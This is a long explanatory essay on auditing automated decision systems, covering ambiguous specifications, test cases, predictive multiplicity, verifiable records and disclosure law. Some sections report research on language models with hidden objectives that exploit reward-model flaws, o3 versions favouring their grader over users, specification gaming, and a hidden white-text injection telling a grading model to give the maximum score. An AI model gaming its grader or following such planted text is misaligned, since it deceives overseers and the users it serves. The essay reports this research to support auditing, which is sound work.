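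(0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers call 0.42 moderate, but it would be a poor result for an audit criterion, which has to be reliable.

Claude and o3 each objected to an answer the other accepted, so a difference in strictness alone doesn't explain their disagreements. When a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, a model supplied one. Claude objected that leaving out established science was inaccurate, while o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. When another user asked how a bank decides on loans, the model gave a simplified example. Claude accepted it, but o3 objected because it had no disclaimer about financial advice. The Spec could settle both disputes by stating whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate and when a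 disclaimer is necessary.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. All three judges were language models, and a panel of trained people might have agreed more. The requests were also designed to be difficult, so the 0.42 figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations. OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec and released newer models, so the exact percentages are out of date.

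Later models may at least be more consistent with themselves. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, a September 2026 audit of 27 models, put ten conflicts between principles to each model in 21 wordings, and asked every question twice with the options in opposite orders. Early Llama-3 chose the same principle both times in 50% of cases, and Claude Opus in 97%. An auditor needs that stability, because a decision that depends on the order of the options isn't an application of the rule. But two stable models can still interpret the same rule differently, as o3 and Claude might have done every time with the home-school curriculum.

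### "Directly supporting patient care"

A short set of instructions can do as much harm as a long specification if its main term is unclear. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 30-day review of all contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program that used a language model to find contracts to cancel, which he called "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and the instructions, or prompts, and published an analysis that June.

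Lavingia had told the model to mark anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and it marked a contract for internet service. That reading is defensible because an internet connection doesn't treat anyone, but a modern hospital can't treat many people without one. ProPublica's analysis also shows that the prompt told the model to keep contracts for medical records and healthcare IT "directly supporting patient care". This exception repeated the unclear phrase without explaining it, so a reader could count the internet connection as part of that IT or not.

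Outsiders could criticise much of this just by reading the prompt, which left "directly" undefined and gave conflicting instructions. They could also question the apparent plan for the department to do more work with its own staff, since ProPublica pointed out that officials were aiming to cut around 80,000 jobs. If the prompt had not been published, outsiders would have seen only a list of contracts and none of these problems.

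However, they couldn't tell from the prompt alone which contracts the model would mark, so they needed its results. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on DOGE's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. This doesn't prove that the model's label caused each cancellation. Lavingia said he would never recommend running his code and following its output.

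Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To 'Munch' Veterans Affairs Contracts* reports that one expert thought AI was "absolutely the wrong tool" for reviewing the contracts. If so, a better definition would not have been enough. ProPublica likewise wrote that neither Lavingia nor the model had the knowledge to make these judgments. For example, a contract for maintaining a machine may not mention which patients depend on it.

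The department could have replaced the phrase with a question for someone who knew the answer, such as "If this service stopped tomorrow, would any clinic have to cancel appointments within a week?" A hospital manager could immediately answer that question about an internet connection. The gene-sequencing contract would probably fail the test, so officials would have to decide openly whether they also wanted to protect research.

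### Examples and precedents

The easiest way to narrow a rule is to add worked examples. The housing agency could keep the phrase "looks inconsistent" and explain that figures of $900 and $1,050 count as inconsistent unless the difference is back pay. A new programmer, reviewer or language model could then compare the next case with that example.

Someone still has to decide whether a new case is similar enough to an example in the rule. The Model Spec that Zhang and colleagues tested included an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider the two requests directly analogous and conclude that the refusals broke the Spec. Another reader of the same example could object that a tobacco company's plan can be entirely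 truthful, while the essay would have to mislead people about medicine.

Precedents are real decisions that bind whoever decides similar cases later, and they include reasons and more detail than an invented example. American courts have used them to clarify "undue hardship", but have developed two different tests. In most of the country, a debtor must show that they can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two federal circuits are more lenient and consider all the relevant circumstances. The same debtor could therefore win in one state and lose in another, so a program must account for where the debtor lives to apply the law correctly.

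People also have to know that the precedents matter. In three of the teams without a lawyer, a participant came across the stricter test online, but none of these teams used it because they thought the text of the statute was enough. An organisation should therefore put binding decisions in the specification, next to the words they interpret.

### Test cases

Test cases are easier to enforce, because a program either gives the expected answer or it doesn't. The three kinds of debt in the bankruptcy study can occur in only seven combinations, so a lawyer could have written the right answer for each in an afternoon. Those tests would have exposed most of the faulty tools. The teams did test their work, but in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in the testing, so nobody who knew the law checked the answers.

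France's tax administration has private test cases written by lawyers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang, a program for running the French tax rules, passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. The paper also describes a study of Italian electoral law in which competing readings gave seats to different deputies when applied to the 2022 data, and only one reading matched the official outcome. Comparing the readings with a real election revealed a disagreement that someone reading the text might have missed.

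A list of tests covers only the situations its writers thought of. Vernie and Grabmair's method can help find others. An agency could give the same specification to two teams, or two language models, and have a solver find the cases where their programs disagree. Staff would decide the right answer to each case and add both to the tests. They would still need some cases from an independent expert, because both programs might contain the same mistake.

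Another option is to write the rule as code from the start, so that nobody has to translate it. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed for law. In a small study, its developers showed French lawyers code for part of the US tax code and asked whether they could certify that it did exactly what the law says and nothing more. Many said no, which the developers thought might be because the lawyers didn't know American tax law. They also thought some training would help.

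Code can also reproduce a bad rule exactly. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines European traffic regulations whose numerical rules have strange consequences, and warns that the drafters could have missed some of these consequences even if they had written the rules as code.

### A record of interpretations

Tests don't reveal some choices of interpretation because everyone has made them the same way without noticing. A project to write France's housing benefit rules in Catala found many such "micro-choices" through legal analysis and interviews, rather than by comparing results. An organisation that finds one should record it, so that the next programmer doesn't make it again by accident and an auditor can see who made it.

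The housing agency's record might include this entry.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Words in the rule | Earnings "differ by more than 10%" |
| Question | 10% of which figure, and does back pay count? |
| Answer | 10% of recorded earnings, leaving out back pay for other months |
| Reason | The agency's rules don't count back pay towards the current month |
| Decided by | Head of payments, 2 April |
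| Test cases | $900 declared and $1,000 recorded: no review. Claim 4127: no review once a payslip confirms the back pay |

The entry is useful even to someone who disagrees with it. A claimants' group could argue that the margin should be wider, and an auditor could check whether the head of payments had the authority to decide. Shay and her colleagues wanted speeding software to be open to similar scrutiny. They warned against leaving such details to an outside contractor, and suggested creating a standards body for automated enforcement and letting the public examine the code.

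The drawback is that the record will grow. After five years the agency might have 300 entries, some contradictory, and reviewers would stop reading them. Somebody has to merge old entries, remove those that no longer apply, and move the most important ones into the rule itself.

In hand-written software, a programmer can change the calculation to match a new entry. With a language model, the agency can add the entry to the instructions, but the model may not follow it reliably. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to choose between 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values from their answers. They then gave each model its own ranking as an instruction and tested it on dilemmas. The instruction didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it.

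A definition of back pay is much more concrete than a ranking of 16 values, so the agency's entry may work better. The agency can check by running the model on the test cases after every new entry, including old cases that the entry wasn't supposed to affect.

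## Gaps between the stated specification and the system that runs

If the housing agency records every interpretation and its software passes every test case, version 4 of the specification will be about as clear as people can make it. It still won't settle how the system treats the shop worker behind claim 4127. Training could have produced a different model from the same objective, or one that meets the objective in a way nobody wanted. The agency could be running a version other than the one on file. Even if the software does exactly what it should, something that happens before or after it runs could cause the worker to be treated unfairly.

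### Equally accurate models that disagree

Under version 4, the data team must predict which payments a reviewer would lower. Several models may do this equally well but give the same person different predictions, a problem computer scientists call predictive multiplicity.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 invented cases, which could be read as housing claims. Suppose the software has data on whether each claimant declared a new job and whether payroll records show one. The payment is wrong whenever the two disagree. The data team wants a scoring rule that adds or subtracts points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold. No rule of this kind classifies more than 75 claims correctly, and four different rules classify exactly 75 correctly.

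| Declared a new job | Payroll shows a new job | Wrong payments | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 of 25 | Leave | Leave | Leave | Review |
| No | Yes | 25 of 25 | Review | Review | Leave | Review |
| Yes | No | 25 of 25 | Review | Leave | Review | Review |
| Yes | Yes | 0 of 25 | Review | Leave | Leave | Leave |

Both rules review any claim with at least one point. Rule A adds a point if payroll shows a new job and another if the claimant declared one. Rule B also adds a point if payroll shows a new job, but subtracts one if the claimant declared it. If a claimant declared a job that payroll doesn't show, rule A reviews the claim and rule B doesn't. The objective gives no reason to prefer either rule.

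Marx and colleagues measure the problem by discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the team swapped its model for a single competing model, here 50%. Ambiguity is the share who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model, here 100%.

The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. When they make opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. Two models that are each wrong about 5% of people can disagree about no more than 10%.

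Models that predict crime are wrong much more often than that. Marx and colleagues built simple models from data ProPublica collected on COMPAS, and the best one was wrong about a third of the time. Another model, with an error rate one percentage point higher, changed the prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin would have changed the prediction. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, this second share ranged from 4% to 53%. In data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for Black defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

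An auditor could easily underestimate these figures. When the researchers trained 1,100 models with a standard statistical package, they found an ambiguity of only 10% in the main COMPAS data, compared with 44% when they searched for the worst case. Training a few alternatives can therefore prove that a decision depends on the choice of model, but can't rule out that dependence.

A more recent study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), reports more reassuring results for RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases and trained new models that were more accurate than the one in use. Similarly accurate models agreed with one another much more often than in the theoretical worst case. This may be partly because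 the researchers didn't allow a model to raise someone's estimated risk for making progress in prison, which ruled out some of the less plausible models.

For inmates on whom the models still disagree, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk any model assigns. This gives inmates the benefit of the doubt, but it must miss at least as many reoffenders as any single model does, and outside auditors had already criticised RisCanvi for missing too many. If the agency applied this policy to the four rules for housing claims, it would review nothing and miss all 50 errors, because no claim gets a "review" from all four rules.

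A majority vote would get all 100 claims right, because each rule makes its mistakes on a different group. Real models tend to share mistakes, so voting helps less. Singh and Castillo also object that combining models makes the result harder to interpret.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models with the same inputs and similar accuracy but slightly different training data. The models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. A more favourable score made little difference to the applicant's chance of admission.

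The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score triggered a decision automatically. No one looked at claim 4127 in this way before the software sent it to review. If an equally accurate model had scored it 0.27, the shop worker would never have received a letter. The result from one university may not apply elsewhere, even where people make the decisions. Lee and colleagues cite research on courts in Virginia, where higher risk scores did lead to longer sentences.

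Marx and colleagues want organisations to report multiplicity as routinely as they report error rates. The agency could record which other models came within one percentage point of model 12, why it chose model 12, and how many claims would have been treated differently under those models. The one-percentage-point margin would itself be a policy parameter, and a tie-breaker may not settle the choice. When the researchers used racial equality in accuracy to choose among the COMPAS models, 102 were still nearly tied.

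### Meeting the objective in the wrong way

All four scoring rules were at least meant to find wrong payments using relevant facts. A model can also meet its stated objective through a loophole. Nyrup defines this, known as specification gaming, as finding a solution that satisfies the formal problem but is undesirable given what the designers intended. A program trained to play a computer game learned to crash the game just before losing. A system for classifying skin lesions learned to rate them as more likely to be cancerous if the photograph included a ruler.

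The housing agency could have a similar problem. Suppose reviewers added the code R7 to a file when they began to suspect an error. A model trained on those files would learn that R7 predicts a lowered payment, and it would do very well on old claims. But a new claim has no code yet when the software scores it, so the model would lack its best predictor and do worse, even though Version 4 would still describe the objective correctly.

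Some people argue that designers should deal with such problems by disclosing the values and choices behind a system. Nyrup thinks this works well for some choices, such as problem formulation, and badly for others. If a company judges employees by their sales figures, its designers can explain why they chose sales and what that leaves out, and an outsider can see that teamwork is missing.

Designers can state that they count a missed error as nine times as bad as a needless review, but they can't disclose a bias in the training data that they don't know about. The hospital software that used cost as a proxy for medical need had such a bias. Finding one requires comparing the predictions with independent evidence.

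Disclosure does very little about specification gaming, because gaming exploits loopholes that nobody thought of. The team behind the skin-lesion system could have honestly published every decision it made without mentioning rulers. Nyrup adds that reporting a system's likely effects, instead of its designers' motives, is better but still depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. Noticing gets harder as systems take on more complex tasks and their loopholes become subtler.

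Tools that explain individual predictions can help by showing how the score changes when an auditor removes the ruler from a photograph, or R7 from a claim. But these tools test only a few changes at a time, and Nyrup warns that they can wrongly suggest that the same factors matter in similar cases.

An auditor also needs to know the original aim. If the specification contains only the formula, crashing the game is a valid way to avoid losing. It counts as a loophole only because the designers wanted a program that plays well, so the specification should include that aim in plain words alongside the formula.

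In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective, to test whether auditors could find it without being told about it. During training, a second model, called a reward model, often scores a language model's answers in place of human raters. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit.

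Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. They searched the training data, probed the model with unusual requests, and used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can label. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not discover the objective.

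This is good evidence that such an audit can succeed, and some evidence that auditors need more than chat access. One unsuccessful team is too few to show how much the access mattered. The researchers had also planted the objective using documents that the teams could find, and an objective that emerged by accident might leave no such documents.

Accidental objectives are a realistic concern. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

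These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how a released model behaves. It does suggest that when the written specification tells a model to serve its users but the grader rewards something slightly different, the grader may be the better guide to what the model has learned. An auditor should ask for the grader's code or instructions, and test the model on cases where the answer the grader rewards differs from the one that serves the user.

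### Proving which version ran

Testing version 12 of a model won't help an auditor check a claim that the agency decided with version 11. The usual evidence is a log that records which version the agency used for each decision. But Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a log is an ordinary computer file and that someone with access can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. Organisations can send important logs to a separate computer that few people can reach. This protects against a dishonest employee, but a dishonest agency could still alter the logs itself.

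Publishing the software wouldn't solve the problem either, because people would still have to trust that the published program was the one that ran. Some American election officials have replaced certified voting software with uncertified updates to get new features or repairs. Experts can also miss faults in public code. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in public code that much of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for two years.

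No auditing program can determine, for all software, whether it obeys a rule such as never sending a claim to review within six months of a clearance. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Take any program, Q, and write a new one that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, sends a recently cleared claim to review. The new program breaks the six-month rule exactly when Q finishes. A checker that always detected this breach would therefore also determine whether Q finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

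Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It rules out a single method for checking all possible programs, but auditors can still check a particular program if programmers write it to be easy to check. If claims can reach the review queue only through one short piece of code that rejects recently cleared claims, programmers may be able to prove mathematically that the rule holds for every possible claim. Testing can't do that, because nobody can try every input. Aircraft manufacturers already use such proofs for some of their software.

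Kroll and colleagues therefore want organisations to design systems for checking from the start. One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency could use it like this:

1. On 1 March, before scoring that month's claims, the agency puts version 4 and model 12 into one file. A program converts the file into a short string of characters, called the commitment, and a second string, called the opening key.
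2. The agency publishes the commitment in a newspaper. It keeps the file and the key secret, and nobody can work out the contents of the file from the commitment.
3. In June, a court orders the agency to give an auditor the file and the key. The auditor uses a program to check that they match the commitment in the newspaper.

If someone had changed the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 in April and the agency handed over the altered file, the check would fail. Finding another file and key that match the same commitment would take an impractical amount of computing.

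The commitment proves that version 4 existed on 1 March, but not that the agency used it. The agency could also have sealed a meaningless file, or could refuse to hand over the key. A court could punish it for that but might never learn what the real policy was.

A zero-knowledge proof can close much of this gap. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a saleswoman could prove that she had paid enough tax without disclosing her prices. For claim 4127, the agency would publish commitments to the policy (A), the facts of the claim (B), and the decision (C), then a proof that applying the policy in A to the facts in B gives the decision in C.

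The shop worker could have an independent group check the proof with its own software. She would then know that the agency had applied the policy it had sealed on 1 March, before scoring her claim. If other people's decisions referred to the same commitment, she would know that the agency had used the same policy for them too. She wouldn't learn the threshold or anyone else's earnings. The proof can also cover some properties of the policy, for instance that a decision would have been the same if the claimant's sex had been different.

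Decisions that involve chance need one more step. Suppose the agency uses its spare reviews to check 20 low-scoring claims at random. An official could rerun the draw until it left out a friend's claim, and the final draw would look as random as any other. To prevent this, the agency could first commit to its software and list of claims, then hold a public draw for one starting number, called a seed, and calculate all its random choices from that number. Anyone with the seed and the other records could then repeat the selection exactly.

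Kroll and colleagues apply these methods to the American diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Programming errors produced the wrong winners in the draw for the 2012 visas. Some applicants also suspect that the government picks people it favours, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who think they must have helped American agencies. The State Department can't easily disprove either suspicion, because nobody can reproduce a draw that takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Publishing every application would expose the applicants. With commitments, a public seed and a zero-knowledge proof, the department could show that it ran the draw properly without naming any applicants.

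Even in this lottery, an official could add invented applicants before the department sealed the list and give a winning place to a friend, so the department would need other safeguards, like those for secure voting. Similarly, the housing agency's proof would confirm that $900 and $1,050 went into the calculation for claim 4127, but not that the extra $150 was back pay.

Kroll and colleagues note that a proof of this kind shows only that an organisation applied its rules consistently, not that the rules are lawful or sensible. The Australian government could have issued a valid proof with every Robodebt letter, confirming that the debt followed from dividing a year's income by 26.

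### A signed record for a language model

An agency that uses a language model to help evaluate research proposals wants to hide its scoring guide, or rubric, so that applicants don't write for the model. But an applicant who loses may want proof that the agency used the approved rubric. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a method that requires less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which it describes as still far too slow for routine use with large language models.

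The method relies on a protected area inside a computer's processor. The processor encrypts this area's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. It also calculates a hash of whatever is loaded there, a short string that changes if any part of the contents changes. In a process called remote attestation, the processor signs this hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and an outsider can check the signature from anywhere.

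Before the competition opens, the agency publishes the hashes of the approved model, rubric and prompt. When a proposal arrives, software records a hash of the original file and then removes anything a human reader wouldn't see, because an applicant could write "assign the maximum score" in white text on a white page. The software records what it removed and a hash of the cleaned text. The model then evaluates that text inside the protected area, and the processor signs the result before it leaves.

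| The auditor checks | A match shows that | It doesn't show that |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of the original file | The record refers to the file the applicant sent | The cleaning removed every hidden instruction |
| The hash of the model, rubric and prompt | The agency loaded the approved versions | The rubric is fair |
| The hash of the result | Nobody changed the scores afterwards | The scores are right |
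| The time on the record | The evaluation came before the dispute | It was the only evaluation |

The last row matters because a language model can give different answers to the same request. An official could evaluate a proposal five times and keep only the record with the most convenient score. Numbering every run inside the protected area would make missing records easier to spot.

Bicakci also warns that everyone has to trust the chip manufacturer, and that the agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps the list of approved versions itself, so an independent body would be a better choice. The paper describes a design but doesn't measure its speed or cost, so an agency would have to test both. A human panel still makes the final decision about each grant, and the signed record covers only the advice the panel received.

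For the housing agency, this method could prove that a language model received the instruction about earnings that "look inconsistent". An auditor would still need the test cases to check whether the model interpreted those words as the agency's managers did.

### Bias that isn't in the code

Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools can't reliably prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie outside the software. Kim was replying to Kroll and colleagues, who had suggested several technical ways to make decisions fairer.

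Kroll and colleagues discuss hiring software that wrongly rates women as weak candidates. An employer that always follows the software hires few women and never discovers the mistake. They suggest that the employer hire some low-rated candidates at random, see how those hires perform, and use the results to correct the model.

Kim replies that hiring more women at random works only if the employer measures performance fairly. The software may reward physical strength in a job that mostly needs nimble fingers. Supervisors may give women worse reviews than they deserve. Women may also do less well because nobody mentors them or colleagues harass them. In all these cases, the additional data would have the same bias and might make the software's mistake look like a fact.

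Selecting people at random also has practical obstacles. A bank would have to lend to people it expected to default, and a parole board would have to release prisoners it thought dangerous. Supervisors must not know which employees the employer hired at random, because they might judge them differently. If most applicants are unqualified, most of the random hires will do badly whatever their sex.

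Kim's objection applies to the housing agency's random check of 20 low-scoring claims. Reviewers who lower payments because documents arrive late will do the same to claims in the random sample. The agency would then learn more about what its reviewers do, but not about which payments are wrong. Independent specialists should check the sample without knowing how the software scored each claim.

Kim has a similar doubt about a proposal that software should treat similar people alike. Someone has to decide which similarities matter and then measure them. An employer might reasonably count leadership, but if its leadership scores come from managers who rarely let women lead, the software could treat people with equal scores identically and still discriminate.

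Kim concludes that organisations must audit the actual results. Kroll and colleagues had been sceptical of audits that look only at inputs and outputs, because these reveal little about why a system treats two people differently. They are right about that, but organisations should still do these audits and then investigate any disparity they find. A proof that the agency applied version 4 to everyone wouldn't show that people with disabilities were more likely to face a review, but a comparison of review rates would.

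Kroll and colleagues also feared that the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) might stop organisations from correcting an algorithm after an audit found bias. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. The court ruled that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination.

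Kim thinks they misread the case, because the city had taken something from particular people who had relied on its announced rules. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid someone to record the study materials for him. An employer that changes its software for future applicants takes nothing comparable from anyone. The police in Buffalo, New York, made a similar change in 2008 when they switched to a new promotion exam. The white officer with the best score on the old exam sued, but a federal appeals court accepted the change in 2013. These cases concern American employment law, so they don't settle what a benefits agency may do, but they weaken the argument that auditing for bias is legally useless.

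Kim's more recent work also looks beyond the software. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reports that Kim now wants to combine discrimination law with broader regulation of algorithms.

An audit of results can't compare groups unless the agency records who belongs to them, and it may not show why their results differ. Suppose reviewers phone claimants only between nine and five, shift workers often miss the call, and reviewers lower the payment of anyone who doesn't answer. Version 4 doesn't mention phone calls. An auditor who looked only at the software would find nothing wrong, and one who looked only at results might conclude that shift workers make more mistakes. To find the cause, someone would have to follow a few dozen claims from the first letter to the final payment and ask the claimants what happened.

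## What the law requires to be written down, and for whom

An auditor can follow those claims only if the agency lets her see its files, and she will learn little from them if nobody was required to record anything useful. Several laws now address access, record-keeping or both. They differ in what an organisation must record and in whether a regulator, a court, the person affected or the public may read it.

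### A file for the regulator

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a specification. Developers of high-risk AI systems, including many systems that assess job applicants, borrowers or benefit claims, must prepare a technical file before anyone uses the system. Under the Act's *Annex IV*, the file must describe the system's intended purpose and version, "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions. It must also record any trade-offs the developer made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's other requirements.

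Suppose the housing agency wrote that its system "is designed to optimise the detection of incorrect payments". This leaves out the target variable. A better entry would be "The model estimates the probability that a reviewer will lower the payment within 30 days. It does not look for underpayments." Annex IV does not specify how precise the entry must be, so the agency could try submitting the first version. A regulator could still press for more detail, because the file must also explain why the performance measures are appropriate and give the system's accuracy for particular groups of people.

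Thresholds are harder to classify because the annex never mentions them. The 0.30 threshold could count as a key design choice or a parameter, but "parameter" could mean learned parameters, policy parameters or both. The duty to document also falls on the developer, so if the agency bought its model from a contractor and set the threshold itself, the contractor's file could be complete without containing 0.30.

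Under the EU AI Act, regulators can demand the technical documentation, but the public gets only a short entry in an EU database. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have required documentation for the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

The duty was originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the duty applies, nobody will know which of the agency's two entries a regulator would accept.

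### An explanation for the person affected

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, the agency said little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It also disclosed a score that rated her credit as very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

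An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the woman who had been scored should receive the data used about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought she should also get a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the year surrounding her own score, so that she could check the explanation.

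In *Automated credit assessment* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

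For claim 4127, such an explanation might read, "If your employer had reported $930 instead of $1,050, we would not have reviewed your claim." This would point the shop worker to the back pay, but she still wouldn't know the threshold or why the agency looks only for overpayments. She might not be entitled to even this explanation, because the right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the agency could argue that its software only chooses whom to check.

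The court also held that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access where it would reveal a trade secret. The ruling instead requires a form of tiered access, in which a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

France goes further for decisions by public bodies. Under a 2017 decree, the body must tell a person who asks how much an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used and where the data came from, what operations it carried out, and what parameters, with their weights where there are any, it applied to that person's case. A French public body using the Austrian jobseekers' system would therefore have to tell a 50-year-old who asked that his age took 0.70 off his total. Larger public bodies must also publish the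 main rules of such systems online.

This duty suits a points system better than a neural network, in which a person's age may have no single weight. France's Constitutional Council partly dealt with that problem in 2018, when it held that a public body can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body's control and approval. The duty also has an exception for information whose disclosure would hinder the detection of offences. The housing agency might invoke this exception for the same reasons it gives when it warns of gaming.

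California's privacy regulations cover businesses, not state agencies. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions about matters such as loans, housing or jobs must explain those decisions on request to the people affected. It must tell them why it used the software, how the software's logic applied to them and what part the output played in the decision. The explanation may include the parameters, but doesn't have to. Separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from automated decisions for four years. An auditor may find this requirement more useful than the explanation, because she couldn't check the explanation without the data.

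| | EU AI Act, Annex IV | GDPR after C-203/22 | France | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Yes | Not by name | Not by name | The purpose of using the software |
| Constraints and thresholds | Not by name | Only as far as the person needs them to understand the result | If they count as parameters | Optional, as parameters |
| Weights | The "relevance" of parameters | How the person's data affected the result | Yes, as applied to the person | Optional |
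| Reasons for the design | Yes, for key choices | No | No | No |
| Reasons for one result | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives it | Regulators | The person affected, with disputed secrets going to an authority or court | The person affected, with the main rules online | The person affected |

People harmed by a bad objective are often in the best position to notice it, as with the liver patients, but the only duty in the table to state what a system optimises is a duty to tell regulators.

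### What courts did about undisclosed choices

Dutch officials used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or road would deposit on protected nature areas, and relied on the results when granting permits. In May 2017 the Netherlands' Council of State pointed out that people objecting to a permit could not check a calculation without knowing the choices behind it. The government therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. This duty is wider than any in the table because everyone receives the assumptions before any dispute begins. The same court still rejected the nitrogen programme in 2019, because it granted permits based on environmental improvements that were not yet certain.

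SyRI, another Dutch system, combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model and indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, in part because nobody, including the judges, had enough verifiable information to check how the system worked. The government's concern might have justified withholding the indicators from the public, but it was a poor reason to withhold information from the court.

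Italy's Council of State heard a case brought by teachers whom an algorithm had sent to distant provinces, apparently without regard to the preferences they had listed. In April 2019 it ruled that the software's rule was a legal rule, even in mathematical form, and that people must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, which data it treats as relevant and what priorities it gives them. In December the court added that a company selling software to the government can't use trade secrecy to withhold this information. Because the priorities must be disclosed, a teacher could learn the order in which the algorithm filled vacancies and challenge it.

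In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity. Civio, a transparency group, had found that the program was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. The country's transparency council had already ordered the release of the program's specification and test results, but not its code. Access to the code matters for a program of hand-written rules because the code can be wrong even when the specification is correct. Source code would be much less help with a trained model.

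The Dutch, Italian and Spanish courts each asked for a different document, which makes sense because the objectors were trying to prove different things. Objectors who suspect a programming error need the code, but those who think the officials' assumptions about nitrogen are too generous could read all of it and still not know where the numbers came from.

### South Africa's published threshold

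A South African court struck down the income threshold for the Social Relief of Distress grant even though officials had published it. The grant pays R370 a month to adults who can't support themselves, and about eight million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Regulations limited the grant to people with "insufficient means", set the threshold at R624 a month, and allowed the benefits agency to check applicants against government databases and their bank accounts.

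Those rules are short and simple, but the High Court judge Twala (2025) found in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that they didn't define "income", and that the automated bank check treated every deposit as income. If a neighbour sent an applicant R700 to buy medicine for him, she would be over the threshold for that month. Twala held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. The government had warned that excluding other payments could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost.

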